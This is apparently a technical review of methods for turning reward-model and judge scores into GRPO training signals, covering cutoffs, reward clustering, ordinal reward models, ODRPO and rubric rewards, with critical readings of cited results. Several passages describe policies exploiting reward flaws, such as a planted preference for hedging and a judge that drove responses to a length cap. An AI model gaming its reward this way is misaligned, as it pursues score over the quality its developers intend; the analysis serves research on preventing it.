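Suppose a prompt's scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point. The true 80th percentile is 0.84 points above the mean, where the density is 0.28. If we estimate that percentile from eight rollouts, the standard error is √(0.16/8)/0.28, or 0.51 points. An estimate one standard error too low or too high would be 0.34 or 1.35 points above the mean, at the 63rd or 91st percentile. A cutoff meant to select the top fifth of the policy's answers could therefore easily select roughly the top third or the top tenth. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 points would take about 200 rollouts.

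The formula assumes a large sample, so it is only a rough guide for eight rollouts, but simple counting leads to a similar conclusion for any continuous distribution. There is a 17% chance (0.8⁸) that none of the eight is in the policy's true top fifth, and a 20% chance that three or more are. A rule that always keeps the best two will therefore often keep too many or too few.

By the same formula, a median baseline computed from eight rollouts with normally distributed scores has a standard error of 0.44 standard deviations, compared with 0.35 for a mean baseline. The median is the better estimate only if the scores have heavy enough tails. A percentile computed over a batch of 1,000 rollouts would be far more precise, with an error of about 0.05 points at the 80th percentile, but the batch would mix prompts whose scores may not be comparable.

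### Two sweeps of the cutoff

Two papers varied a cutoff and compared the results, but both filter rollouts by likelihood, not by reward.

*Filter, Then Reweight* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies on-policy distillation, in which a small student model writes the rollouts and a teacher model supplies the training signal. Each token's advantage is its log-probability under the teacher minus its log-probability under the student. Li and colleagues rank the rollouts in a batch by the teacher's average log-probability per token and discard the lowest. They argue that a teacher gives unreliable guidance on reasoning it would hardly ever write itself, whether or not the reasoning is correct.

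With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student, average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks was:

| Share of rollouts discarded | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 59.0% | 58.5% | 60.8% | 58.8% | 58.1% |

Much of the peak at 20% may be chance. The 20% setting is the only one that beats using no filter, by 1.8 points, and if it were a real optimum, nearby settings would probably help too. Li and colleagues report no repeated runs, and they chose the setting on the same benchmarks they use for their main results. Their other sweeps are also uneven. As they raised the weight on the teacher's confidence from 0.25 to 5, the average went from 58.7% to 58.2%, then 60.8%, 59.4%, 59.4% and 60.6%.

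Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, discard rollouts from the opposite end. Their method, LGPO, drops those that the policy itself considers most likely. It does without PPO's clipping, so this gate is the only thing that restrains the update. The reason for dropping likely rollouts is that changing a probability p by a small amount δ requires a KL divergence of at least about

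$$\frac{\delta^2}{2p(1-p)}$$

The same small change costs about 25 times as much at p = 0.99 as at p = 0.5.

The paper fixes the cutoff at an average log-probability of −0.15 per token, or a typical token probability of 0.86. It tested different cutoffs with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown, a task where the model uses arithmetic to reach a target number, but describes the results only in words. Looser cutoffs, which dropped only the most likely rollouts, made training collapse early. Stricter ones discarded too much signal, so the reward levelled off lower and training still became unstable later. The paper recommends setting the cutoff near the top 10 to 20% of sampled responses by likelihood, which means using a percentile once to choose a fixed threshold.

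The choice of rollouts to drop mattered more than the number dropped. Training collapsed within 100 steps when the same share was dropped at random. It also collapsed when the gate kept likely rollouts with negative advantages, though the paper does not give the step. The gate removed 24.7% of training tokens, but almost half of those already had an advantage of zero, so less signal was lost than this figure suggests. The exact cutoff might matter less when clipping is in place as a second restraint.

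Neither sweep shows where to set a threshold on reward, because a response's likelihood does not determine its reward. The comparison of K values by Wu and colleagues is the closest test of a reward percentile, but it covers only one model and right-or-wrong rewards. A developer with a continuous reward would have to run a new sweep, repeat each setting, and judge the results by a measure other than that reward.

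## Does grouping a reward model's scores into a few levels improve training?

Giving nearby scores the same level removes the differences between them before GRPO can enlarge them. This directly addresses the problem of the four equally good answers that scored from 7.0 to 7.3, which none of the methods described so far handles well.

Grouping scores into a few levels works only if the boundaries between the levels are in the right places. Viswanathan and colleagues developed a method for finding these boundaries. In their experiments, it often kept a flawed reward model from damaging the policy, but the evidence that it makes a policy better than it was before training is weaker.

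### Ranking well and still being oversensitive

A request to name a winner at Wimbledon 2019 has several correct answers. Viswanathan and colleagues scored some of them with Skywork V1, an open reward model. Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, scored −1.3. Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, scored −19.3, slightly below the −18.8 for Jack Sock, a wrong answer. The two correct answers are 18 points apart, although the request gives no reason to prefer either.

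This example contains two kinds of mistake. Scoring Farah below Sock is a failure of discriminative ability, the probability that a better response gets a higher score than a worse one. Scoring Farah far below Djokovic is a failure of specificity, the probability that two equally good responses get the same score. Oversensitivity is one minus specificity. Continuous scores almost never tie exactly, so both definitions allow a tolerance ε:

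$$D(\epsilon)=P\big(r(a)>r(b)+\epsilon \mid u(a)>u(b)\big)$$

$$\operatorname{Spec}(\epsilon)=P\big(|r(a)-r(b)|\le\epsilon \mid u(a)=u(b)\big)$$

Here r is the reward model's score and u is the true quality, which the paper assumes comes in whole levels.

A simple model shows how far apart the two measures can be. Suppose each level of quality is worth s points and the reward model adds an error η:

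$$r(y)=s\,u(y)+d+\eta(y),\qquad \eta\sim\text{Uniform}(-s/2,\;s/2)$$

A given response always gets the same error, so a policy can learn it. One extra level of quality adds s points, and the errors of two responses differ by less than s. The better response therefore always scores higher, and this reward model would be 100% accurate on a benchmark that only compares better responses with worse ones. But two equally good responses almost never have the same error, so its specificity at zero tolerance is 0%.

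A tolerance helps only partly. If we measure ε in units of s, then for adjacent levels

$$D(\epsilon)=1-\frac{\epsilon^2}{2},\qquad \operatorname{Spec}(\epsilon)=1-(1-\epsilon)^2$$

With ε = 0.1, discriminative ability is 99.5% but specificity is only 19%. Their average peaks at 83% when ε = 2/3, but that tolerance hides 22% of the real one-level differences.

### Where the threshold has to go

Suppose there are only two levels, with bad responses scoring between −0.5 and 0.5 and good ones between 0.5 and 1.5. If we replace scores below 0.5 with 0 and scores above 0.5 with 1, every bad response gets 0 and every good response gets 1, which makes discriminative ability and specificity both 100%.

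If we move the threshold to 1.0, half of the good responses get 0. Discriminative ability falls to 50%, and two good responses get different rewards half of the time. More generally, let δ be the distance from a level's average score to the threshold, in units of s. As long as the threshold lies within the level's range, a share 1/2 − δ of its responses scores above the threshold. The probability that two of them get different rewards is then

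$$2\Big(\tfrac12-\delta\Big)\Big(\tfrac12+\delta\Big)=\tfrac12-2\delta^2$$

This is zero when δ is 1/2 or −1/2, midway between two adjacent levels, and largest when the threshold passes through the level's average.

A badly placed threshold can be worse than none, because it separates equally good responses by the errors in their scores, which grouping was supposed to prevent. If two good responses score 0.99 and 1.01, a threshold at 1.0 makes their rewards as different as those of a good response and a bad one.

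Real errors also don't stop neatly at s/2. Suppose they follow a normal distribution and the two levels are two standard deviations apart. The formulas in the paper's appendix, plus a short calculation for the reversals, then give these results for a good response compared with a bad one:

| | Right order | Tie | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 92.1% | 0% | 7.9% |
| Threshold at the midpoint | 70.8% | 26.7% | 2.5% |

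Even the best threshold removes almost a quarter of the right comparisons along with about two-thirds of the wrong ones. Specificity rises to 73%, and Viswanathan and colleagues prove that the threshold always raises the average of the two measures for any tolerance smaller than one level. But that average gives equal weight to losing a real distinction and inventing a false one, which may not suit every task.

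In practice, the developer doesn't know where the midpoint is, and it varies between prompts because both the zero point d and the spacing s can vary. For the Wimbledon question, no threshold could separate all the correct answers from the wrong ones, since one correct answer scored below a wrong one.

### Reward clustering

Reward clustering, the paper's practical method, looks for levels within each group of rollouts. It needs no extra training and works with any neural network reward model.

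First, the program scores each rollout four more times with dropout, which randomly switches off a small share of the network's units, here 2%. The four scores differ slightly. Their spread around the ordinary score μ̂ gives a standard deviation for the rollout:

$$\hat\sigma_i=\sqrt{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(r_i^{(t)}-\hat\mu_i\big)^2},\qquad T=4$$

Next, it treats the scores as independent normal variables and calculates, for every pair of rollouts, the probability that their rewards differ by less than a chosen amount Δ:

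$$P(|r_i-r_j|<\Delta)=\Phi\!\Big(\frac{\Delta-m}{w}\Big)-\Phi\!\Big(\frac{-\Delta-m}{w}\Big)$$

Here m is the difference between the two ordinary scores, w = √(σ̂ᵢ² + σ̂ⱼ²) is the standard deviation of that difference, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

It then repeatedly merges the most similar rollouts and clusters, as long as every pair of rollouts within a cluster has a probability above a cutoff p*. This rule, called complete linkage, prevents a chain of small differences from joining two very different scores. Finally, the program orders the clusters by average score and uses their ranks as the rewards. In the paper's training runs, the whole procedure increased the time needed for GRPO by 15%.

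To apply the method to the eight invented scores, suppose that Δ is 1 point, p* is 0.8 and every dropout standard deviation is 0.2. Two rollouts can then share a cluster if their scores differ by less than about 0.76 points. The table shows the resulting GRPO advantages alongside those from a split at the group's median.

| Score | Cluster rank | Raw advantage | Clustered advantage | Median-split advantage |
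|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | −0.97 | −1.60 | −1 |
| 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 1 | −0.56 to −0.44 | −0.44 | −1 |
| 1.2 | 1 | −0.38 | −0.44 | +1 |
| 2.1, 2.2 | 2 | +0.16, +0.22 | +0.73 | +1 |
| 6.0 | 3 | +2.47 | +1.90 | +1 |

The two good answers now get the same substantial push, and the exploit's share of the upward push falls from 87% to 57%. That share would stay at 57% even if the exploit scored 60, because only its rank counts. The exploit still has the largest advantage because clustering preserves order. The four answers scoring from 7.0 to 7.3 form a single cluster, so their advantages are all zero, which none of the transforms could achieve.

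The result depends heavily on Δ. With Δ at 2.5, the good answers fall into the same cluster as the weak ones, and only the exploit is in a separate cluster. The exploit then gets the maximum advantage of +2.65, while the good answers get −0.38. Using ranks also discards the size of the gaps between clusters, so two clusters that only just failed to merge get the same advantages as two that are far apart.

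Viswanathan and colleagues set Δ to 10 points for Skywork V1 and its successor V2, 5 for a reward model called GRM and 0.08 for ArmoRM. They set the cutoff p* to 0.6 for GRM and 0.8 for the others. With these settings, if the dropout standard deviations are below about 2.5 points, Skywork's scores for seven of the Wimbledon answers form two clusters. The upper cluster contains Djokovic and the two women's doubles champions, and the lower contains the two men's doubles champions and both wrong answers. The raw scores rank the correct answer above the wrong one in nine of the ten possible pairs, while the clusters do so in six and tie the other four.

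ArmoRM's scores for answers to the same question all lie between 0.031 and 0.084. Unless dropout moves each score by more than about 0.02, all the answers fall into one cluster and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Clustering therefore also acts as a prompt filter, and a large Δ can create many zero-variance groups.

It is unclear how much the dropout step contributes. Reward models usually train without dropout, and the paper acknowledges that the spread then doesn't measure the model's uncertainty exactly. The spread also can't reveal a persistent error, because a reward model that overrates lists will do so on every pass. Clustering can remove such an error only if the error is smaller than Δ. Increasing the passes from 3 to 12 made almost no difference on the benchmark described below. A simpler method that merges scores within a fixed distance might do as well, but the paper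 doesn't report that comparison.

### The cost on a benchmark with several right answers

RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, has a section called Ties for questions with more than one right answer. Viswanathan and colleagues treated all the right answers to a question as equally good. They also treated all the wrong ones as equally bad, which is questionable because a nearly right answer may be better than nonsense. They rescaled the scores for each question and counted differences of up to 0.10 as ties. The table gives discriminative ability first and specificity second, in percent.

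| Reward model | Raw score | Median split | Reward clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 / 42.4 | 67.6 / 60.4 | 97.4 / 52.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 / 45.2 | 67.3 / 60.1 | 96.0 / 50.4 |
| GRM | 97.0 / 41.4 | 66.5 / 59.4 | 82.6 / 78.5 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 / 35.4 | 65.7 / 58.7 | 85.4 / 56.0 |

All four reward models order right and wrong answers well, but they give different scores to equally good answers more than half of the time. Clustering the scores raises the average of the two measures for every model, by 1.5 to 11.4 points. Averaging the dropout scores without clustering doesn't help, so the benefit must come from the clustering.

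The median split ignores quality and always puts half of the answers above the threshold, whether one of them is right or nearly all are. If a quarter of the answers are right, even a reward model that ranks them perfectly gets a discriminative ability of only 67%, because a third of the wrong answers also land in the upper half. The measured values are close to 67% for every reward model, which suggests that the splitting rule causes the low values. A median split would also give two of the four answers scored from 7.0 to 7.3 an advantage of +1 and the other two −1, so it doesn't solve the problem that motivates rounding.

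Clustered scores look worse than the original scores on the benchmark's own measures. The accuracy measure counts a question as correct only if every right answer scores above every wrong one, so a single tie between a right and a wrong answer is a failure. Clustering lowered accuracy from 99.0% to 74.5% for Skywork V1 and from 83.3% to 35.3% for GRM. Such a tie does less harm in training than a reversal, because it doesn't teach the policy to prefer either answer, while a reversal would teach it to prefer the wrong one. Still, clustering GRM's scores created these ties on nearly half of the questions.

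The size of the benefit is also uncertain for Skywork V1. In the experiment that varies the number of dropout passes, the default setting has a specificity of 43.6%, barely above the 42.4% of the raw scores. The main results give 52.5% for what seems to be the same setting, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

### A planted preference for hedging

Benchmarks don't show whether a policy will exploit the differences that clustering removes. To test this, Viswanathan and colleagues built reward models with a known flaw. Most of the training pairs taught the reward model to prefer responses that followed an instruction. In the rest, both responses followed the instruction or both failed to, and the reward model learned to prefer the one with hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". These hedging pairs made up 10% of the training pairs in one version and 20% in the other.

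Policies trained on the raw scores first got better at following instructions, then got worse. At 20%, hedging increased sharply. One policy answered a riddle by naming a casino, and later in training it repeatedly used "possibly" in its explanation. The policy trained on clustered rewards hedged less, settled on a sensible answer and kept its ability to follow instructions.

GRPO's normalisation probably makes the flaw worse. Once all eight rollouts for a prompt follow the instruction, their scores differ mainly because some hedge more than others, and normalisation scales up that difference, as it does the small length penalty in an all-correct group. Clustering prevents this if the bonus for hedging is smaller than Δ.

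The experiment also tested clipping, which limited the 20% most extreme scores. Clipping did well when 10% of the pairs rewarded hedging and very badly when 20% did. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that when the flaw is stronger, clipping undermines the main goal instead of containing the exploit. This could happen if most responses already follow the instruction, so that those that fail get the extreme low scores. Clipping would then reduce the penalty for failing but not the score differences caused by hedging.

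These results, each averaged over three runs, are good evidence that clustering can suppress a small, consistent bias. But the setup matches the theory closely. The designers knew that the bias was minor compared with the main goal, and a developer with an ordinary reward model can't be sure of this.

### Training with four real reward models

The main experiment used the same four reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO and eight rollouts per prompt. Half of the 60,000 prompts came from datasets of mathematics problems and precise instructions, and half from real conversations with chatbots. Training used no verifiers, even for the mathematics. The tests were GSM8K, MATH and IFEval, which checks whether responses obey constraints such as a word limit. Each entry gives the average Viswanathan and colleagues report over three runs, first with raw scores and then with clustered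 scores.

| Test and KL coefficient | Untrained | Skywork V1 | Skywork V2 | GRM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 0.01 | 77.3 | 77.0 → 84.4 | 56.6 → 83.3 | 68.5 → 76.2 | 3.6 → 2.2 |
| MATH, 0.01 | 47.2 | 48.0 → 49.6 | 50.1 → 47.8 | 39.5 → 45.9 | 19.1 → 38.0 |
| IFEval, 0.01 | 77.5 | 52.6 → 55.8 | 77.9 → 79.1 | 43.5 → 63.0 | 53.0 → 77.8 |
| GSM8K, 0.05 | 77.3 | 86.6 → 86.2 | 84.3 → 81.9 | 80.2 → 80.1 | 15.5 → 32.2 |
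| MATH, 0.05 | 47.2 | 51.9 → 52.6 | 51.6 → 33.4 | 48.5 → 49.0 | 20.8 → 45.1 |
| IFEval, 0.05 | 77.5 | 76.3 → 77.0 | 81.8 → 82.5 | 66.1 → 69.1 | 60.0 → 80.0 |

The average rose in 18 of the 24 comparisons. By the paper's count, 10 improved by more than one standard deviation and none became significantly worse. In a summary posted with the paper, its first author says that clustering maintained or improved the usefulness for training of every reward model they tried. Viswanathan and colleagues cite this as evidence that oversensitivity makes a reward model bad for training.

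"None became significantly worse" is a weak claim when there are only three runs per setting and some of them fail completely. With Skywork V2 and the higher KL coefficient, the MATH score fell from 51.6 to 33.4, but this doesn't count as significantly worse because the clustered runs had a standard deviation of 28.3. Two runs near 50 and one near 1 would produce that average and spread. According to the paper, one run had started answering the worked examples in the test prompt instead of the question.

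The same caution applies to the largest apparent gain for Skywork V2, from 56.6 to 83.3 on GSM8K. The raw runs had a standard deviation of 47.7, which fits two runs near 84 and one near 1. So each treatment seems to have had one failed run with this reward model, and the successful runs scored about the same. Three runs are too few to establish which treatment fails more often. A smaller decline, from 50.1 to 47.8 on MATH, is larger than the standard deviation of either set of runs, and it would get the label if the two ranges didn't overlap. If improvements must also have ranges that don't overlap, the printed figures support eight improvements, plus one borderline case.

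Only two of the eight clear improvements ended noticeably above the untrained model: Skywork V1 on GSM8K with the lower KL coefficient, and ArmoRM on IFEval with the higher one. In the other six, training on raw scores had made the policy worse, and clustering reversed some or all of the decline. With GRM on IFEval, for example, clustering raised the result from 43.5 to 63.0, still 14.5 points below the untrained model. Over all 24 comparisons, policies trained on clustered scores beat the untrained model 13 times, and those trained on raw scores did so 10 times.

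For three of the four reward models, a stronger KL penalty helped more than clustering. Raw scores with a KL coefficient of 0.05 beat clustered scores with a coefficient of 0.01 on every test with Skywork V1, Skywork V2 and GRM. At a coefficient of 0.05, clustering added at most 3 points for these models. Clustering helped ArmoRM much more, raising MATH from 20.8 to 45.1 and IFEval from 60.0 to 80.0.

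Part of the benefit may come from the KL penalty. When all of a group's scores fall into one cluster, only the penalty acts on the policy, so clustering slows the policy's drift much as a larger penalty coefficient would. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that rounding may slow learning and lower a model's peak ability. To separate the penalty's effect from the rest of the benefit of clustering, we would need to know how many groups ended up in a single cluster and compare policies at the same KL divergence from the reference model.

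The experiments also cover only one base model and one algorithm. Small score differences do less harm without GRPO's normalisation, so grouping scores may help less in PPO. The settings for Δ and p* came from only 13 handwritten prompts. That may be enough to find the rough scale of a reward model's scores, but the score gap between equally good answers could easily differ between a riddle and a long essay.

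### Training the levels into the reward model

A developer can ask people how large a difference is instead of guessing Δ afterwards. In some preference datasets, annotators say whether one response is slightly better, better or significantly better than another, or about equal to it. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training uses only which response they preferred. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train the reward model to predict the full labels, which makes it an ordinal reward model.

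Their method learns thresholds along with the scores, and applies them to the difference between two scores. If z = r(y) − r(y′), and the thresholds closest to zero are ζ₁ and ζ₋₁, the probability of the label "about equal" is

$$P(\text{about equal})=\sigma(\zeta_1-z)-\sigma(\zeta_{-1}-z)$$

where σ is the sigmoid. With thresholds at 1 and −1, the probability is 46% for two responses with the same score and 22% for two that are 2 points apart. Further thresholds separate the stronger preferences. Training also has to penalise large thresholds, because otherwise it could keep reducing the loss on correctly labelled data by multiplying all the scores and thresholds by an ever larger number.

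Afsharrad and colleagues ran tests with three base models, two datasets and two benchmarks. The version with symmetric thresholds had the highest average score in 7 of the 12 combinations, against methods that use hand-chosen margins or weights for stronger preferences. On held-out comparisons, 72.5% of its predictions of preference strength were within one level of the annotators' label, compared with at most 48.7% for ordinary reward models with thresholds fitted after training. Levels added after training, as in reward clustering, may therefore miss distinctions that people make.

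In one comparison with a standard Bradley–Terry model, the number of ranking errors on a benchmark fell from 433 to 282, and their average size fell from 3.8 points to 0.5. The drop in size is hard to interpret, because the two models may use different scales and GRPO would remove any difference in scale anyway.

Viswanathan and colleagues describe ordinal reward models as structurally identical to discretised ones, but this version still outputs a continuous score for each response. Training directly on that score would give the answers from 7.0 to 7.3 four different rewards. The thresholds only determine which pairs are about equal, which isn't enough to define levels. Answers at 1.0 and 1.8 may be about equal, as may those at 1.8 and 2.6, while those at 1.0 and 2.6 are not. A developer would still need to cluster the scores, though the learned thresholds could replace the hand-set Δ in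 that step. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) avoids this problem by having the reward model assign each individual response a probability for every rating level.

Ordinal training needs graded preference labels, which are less common than simple choices between two responses. Afsharrad and colleagues also judge their reward models by benchmark scores and agreement with annotators, not by the policies trained with them. It is therefore an open question whether learned levels make training more stable than clustered ones.

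## How should the grades of a model judge be turned into updates?

A model judge that grades responses from 1 to 10 already gives discrete scores, so they don't need rounding. But the judge may give the same response a 4 one time and an 8 the next, and GRPO treats every grade as exact. A developer can address this by changing how the grades enter the advantage, collecting more information from the judge, or asking it narrower questions.

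### How well do repeated grades agree?

Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026), in *ODRPO*, measured the inconsistency of one judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B. They took 1,000 prompts, sampled eight responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and had the judge grade every response 16 times. Each round of grading ranks the eight responses, and a statistic called Kendall's W measures how well the rankings agree. If Rᵢ is the sum of response i's ranks over N rounds and M is the number of responses, then, ignoring ties,

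$$W=\frac{12}{N^2(M^3-M)}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(R_i-\bar R\big)^2$$

W is 1 if every round produces the same ranking. Random rankings give about 1/N on average, which is 0.06 here. The median W over the 1,000 prompts was 0.614, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.59 between pairs of rounds. Patel and colleagues conjecture that stable training needs a W of at least 0.9.

A low W doesn't always mean that the judge confuses good responses with bad ones. If eight responses are equally good, even an excellent judge can only rank them by chance and gets a low W. The spread of the grades given to a single response is clearer evidence. In the worst cases, the standard deviation was about 4.5, roughly the largest possible on this scale, which means that about half the grades were 1s and half were 10s. The grading prompt may have contributed, because it told the judge to give the lowest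 grade to any response that broke a requirement, such as factual accuracy. One doubtful fact could therefore decide between a high grade and a 1.

Model judges were also unstable in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), where win rates from repeated judging had a standard deviation of more than 20% of their mean. The project excluded model judges from training and evaluation.

### One advantage for each level

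ODRPO, the method that Patel and colleagues propose, replaces a grade from 1 to K with K yes-or-no results. A grade of 7 out of 10 passes levels 1 to 7 and fails levels 8 to 10. The method then computes a separate GRPO advantage at each level and adds them up:

$$r_i^{(k)}=\mathbf 1\{r_i\ge k\},\qquad A_i^{(k)}=\frac{r_i^{(k)}-\mu^{(k)}}{\sigma^{(k)}},\qquad A_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w^{(k)}A_i^{(k)}$$

Here μ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the share of the group that reaches level k, σ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the standard deviation at that level, and w⁽ᵏ⁾ is the level's weight. A level contributes nothing if every rollout reaches it or none does. The last step normalises the sums across the whole batch.

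The paper tests two weighting schemes. Gini weighting favours levels that about half of the group reaches:

$$w^{(k)}=\sqrt k\,\big(0.1+4\mu^{(k)}(1-\mu^{(k)})\big)$$

Gini-Median weighting also multiplies 4μ⁽ᵏ⁾(1 − μ⁽ᵏ⁾) by e^(−(m−k)/2) at levels below the group's median grade m, so it gives little weight to levels that most of the group has passed.

Patel and colleagues argue that the split confines a wrong grade to a few levels and keeps it from distorting the whole group's mean and standard deviation. To test this, suppose seven responses correctly receive the grades 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 7, and an eighth, which deserves a 5, receives a 10. The table shows the resulting advantages, with each column rescaled to a standard deviation of 1.

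| Grade | GRPO with the correct 5 | GRPO | ODRPO, equal weights | ODRPO, Gini | ODRPO, Gini-Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1.64 | −1.31 | −1.30 | −1.21 | −1.12 |
| 5 (two responses) | −0.63 | −0.73 | −0.63 | −0.79 | −0.82 |
| 6 (two responses) | +0.38 | −0.15 | −0.17 | −0.18 | −0.20 |
| 7 (two responses) | +1.39 | +0.44 | +0.29 | +0.48 | +0.47 |
| 10 (deserves 5) | −0.63 | +2.19 | +2.30 | +2.18 | +2.21 |
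| Share of upward push for the 10 | 0% | 71% | 80% | 69% | 70% |

With equal weights, the wrong grade gets a larger share of the upward push than under GRPO. Only the response graded 10 reaches levels 8, 9 and 10, so the standard deviation at each of these levels is just 0.33 and the response gets an advantage of 2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. The weighting schemes bring its share back to about what it was under GRPO. They reduce the weight of levels that only one response reaches, but the factor √k raises the weight of high levels again.

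The claim about isolation is partly right. Before the final normalisation, the mistaken grade of 10 reduces the gap between the responses graded 7 and 6 by only 11% with equal weights, compared with 42% under GRPO. But the response given that grade gets a sum of 10.4, over three times what the best responses would get if all the grades were correct, and normalising over a batch of hundreds of rollouts does little to limit this sum.

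The method does better when the wrong grade is too low. Suppose the grades are 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9 and a 1 that should have been an 8. With correct grades, GRPO's advantages for the responses graded 9 and 7 would differ by 2.83. The mistake reduces this difference to 0.83 under GRPO, and to 1.88 under ODRPO with Gini-Median weights, rescaled as in the table. Gini-Median weighting discounts most of the levels that the mistaken 1 fails, because they lie below the median. With equal weights the difference is only 0.64, so the protection here comes from the weights rather than from splitting the grades into levels. A judge with a veto rule probably gives more undeserved low grades than undeserved 10s.

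The paper's theory also shows why rarely reached levels count for so much. For large groups and equal weights, ODRPO's expected update on a prompt follows the gradient of

$$J=\frac{2}{\pi}\sum_{m=2}^{K}\arcsin\sqrt{P_m}$$

where P_m is the probability that a response gets at least grade m. The slope of each term is proportional to 1/√(P_m(1 − P_m)), so a small increase in P_m counts about five times as much when P_m is 1% as when it is 50%. Patel and colleagues prove that ordinary GRPO with several reward levels doesn't follow the gradient of any such function, and they regard this as a source of instability. But they acknowledge that Gini-Median weighting and batch normalisation break the guarantee for ODRPO too, and their experiments used batch normalisation.

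### How large are the gains?

Patel and colleagues trained two models for one pass through the UltraFeedback dataset, with one grade per rollout. They compared ODRPO with GRPO and with MaxRL, which resembles GRPO but divides by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. The table gives the average of three benchmarks. FACTS tests whether answers stay faithful to a document, AlpacaEval measures how often they beat the untrained model's answers, and IFEval tests whether they follow precise instructions.

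| Model and base method | No split | ODRPO, Gini | ODRPO, Gini-Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 0.469 | 0.475 | 0.481 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MaxRL | 0.445 | 0.458 | 0.460 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 0.442 | 0.448 | 0.449 |
| Qwen3-4B, MaxRL | 0.438 | 0.448 | 0.452 |

The averages improved in all eight comparisons, by 0.6 to 1.5 points out of 100. The 14.8% gain in the abstract is the relative improvement over MaxRL for Qwen2.5-7B on FACTS, from 0.142 to 0.163. Plain GRPO scored higher on the same test, at 0.190.

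The paper reports no repeated runs or error bars for these scores. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate of 57% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, which is larger than the 1.2 points that Gini-Median weighting gained over GRPO there. GRPO's training reward crashed about 60% of the way through one run, while ODRPO's kept rising, but one can't tell from a single run how often that happens.

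It is also doubtful that the gains come from suppressing noise. In a separate test with Qwen2.5-7B, equal weights averaged 0.478, almost as much as Gini-Median weights, although they enlarge the effect of an aberrant 10 in the example above. In another experiment, Patel and colleagues had the judge grade each rollout 8, 16 or 32 times and used the most common grade. MaxRL's AlpacaEval result rose from 53.2% with one grade to a best of 54.6% with 16, while ODRPO with Gini-Median weights rose from 57.2% with one grade to 59.8% with 32. If ODRPO worked mainly by limiting random errors, its lead over MaxRL should have shrunk as voting removed them, but it was larger with 32 grades than with one.

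### Getting more out of the judge

The most direct way to reduce random errors is to average several grades. For the median prompt, grades from different rounds have a correlation of 0.59. At that correlation, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.85 for the average of 4 rounds and 0.96 for 16. Voting, which takes the most common grade, is less efficient than averaging, which may be one reason it helped MaxRL so little. Both methods require another call to a large model for each extra grade.

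A cheaper method reads the judge's token probabilities. Before a judge outputs a grade, it assigns a probability to each possible digit, and the expected grade is

$$E=\sum_k k\,p(k)$$

A judge's expected grade is the average of the possible grades, weighted by their probabilities. If the judge grades without reasoning first, one call is enough to get the average that endless repeated sampling would approach. *TrustJudge* (2025) proves that the expected grade can distinguish responses with the same most likely grade. For example, a judge that gives 4 a probability of 90% and 5 a probability of 10% has an expected grade of 4.1, while probabilities of 60% and 40% give 4.4, although 4 is the most likely grade both times. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found the expected grade more accurate than the most likely one in 92 of 120 comparisons, which tested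 judging but not training. Expected grades almost never tie, so GRPO can enlarge a meaningless difference, such as that between 4.10 and 4.12. Reward clustering addresses this problem.

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions, using expected grades from judges that graded each response against a list of criteria. The untrained model scored 0.257 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and the trained model scored from 0.296 to 0.339, depending on which of five judges was used. Training on the average of two judges' grades gave 0.307, compared with 0.296 and 0.338 for training on each judge's grades separately.

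The paper combines judges in two other ways. One averages their expected grades, weighting each judge by 1/(1 + V), where V is the variance of its grade distribution, so that uncertain judges count for less. The other drops any rollout on which the judges differ by more than a set fraction of the grading scale. It does this by replacing the rollout's reward with the mean reward of the other rollouts in its group, which makes its advantage zero.

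Adding the drop rule to the plain average raised the HealthBench score from 0.307 to 0.347, although it removed only about 5% of the rollouts. Confidence weighting without the drop rule reached 0.330, slightly below the score from training with the better of the two judges alone. Combining confidence weighting with the drop rule reached 0.364. One of the two judges also graded the final test, which could have favoured this result, but a model trained with that judge alone did not score especially well. On a science benchmark, the combination scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference of less than one question on a test of about 100.

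These treatments can't remove an error that a judge makes every time, or one that two judges share. With one judge, 97% of the model's responses reached a cap of 4,000 characters after training, up from 4% before, and the model's score on a sample of HealthBench fell from 0.266 to 0.208. An explicit length penalty worked better against this kind of error. With another judge, the penalty cut the average response from 3,869 to 1,815 characters and raised the score from 0.296 to 0.314.

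Scoring the same responses more than once can also show whether a judge is consistent enough to train with. *Thomson* (2026), a report on adapting large models for national use, screens judge-based rewards this way.

### Many small questions instead of one grade

A judge's grades may be inconsistent partly because it has to weigh several considerations at once. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* models a judge that balances the interests of several people, using slightly different weights each time. The more these people would disagree about a response, the more the changes in weights alter its grade. Writing the weights down in advance removes this source of error.

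*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes such a reward. Each prompt has a list of criteria with fixed weights, the rubric, and a judge decides whether the response meets each one:

$$r=\frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k w_k},\qquad c_k\in\{0,1\}$$

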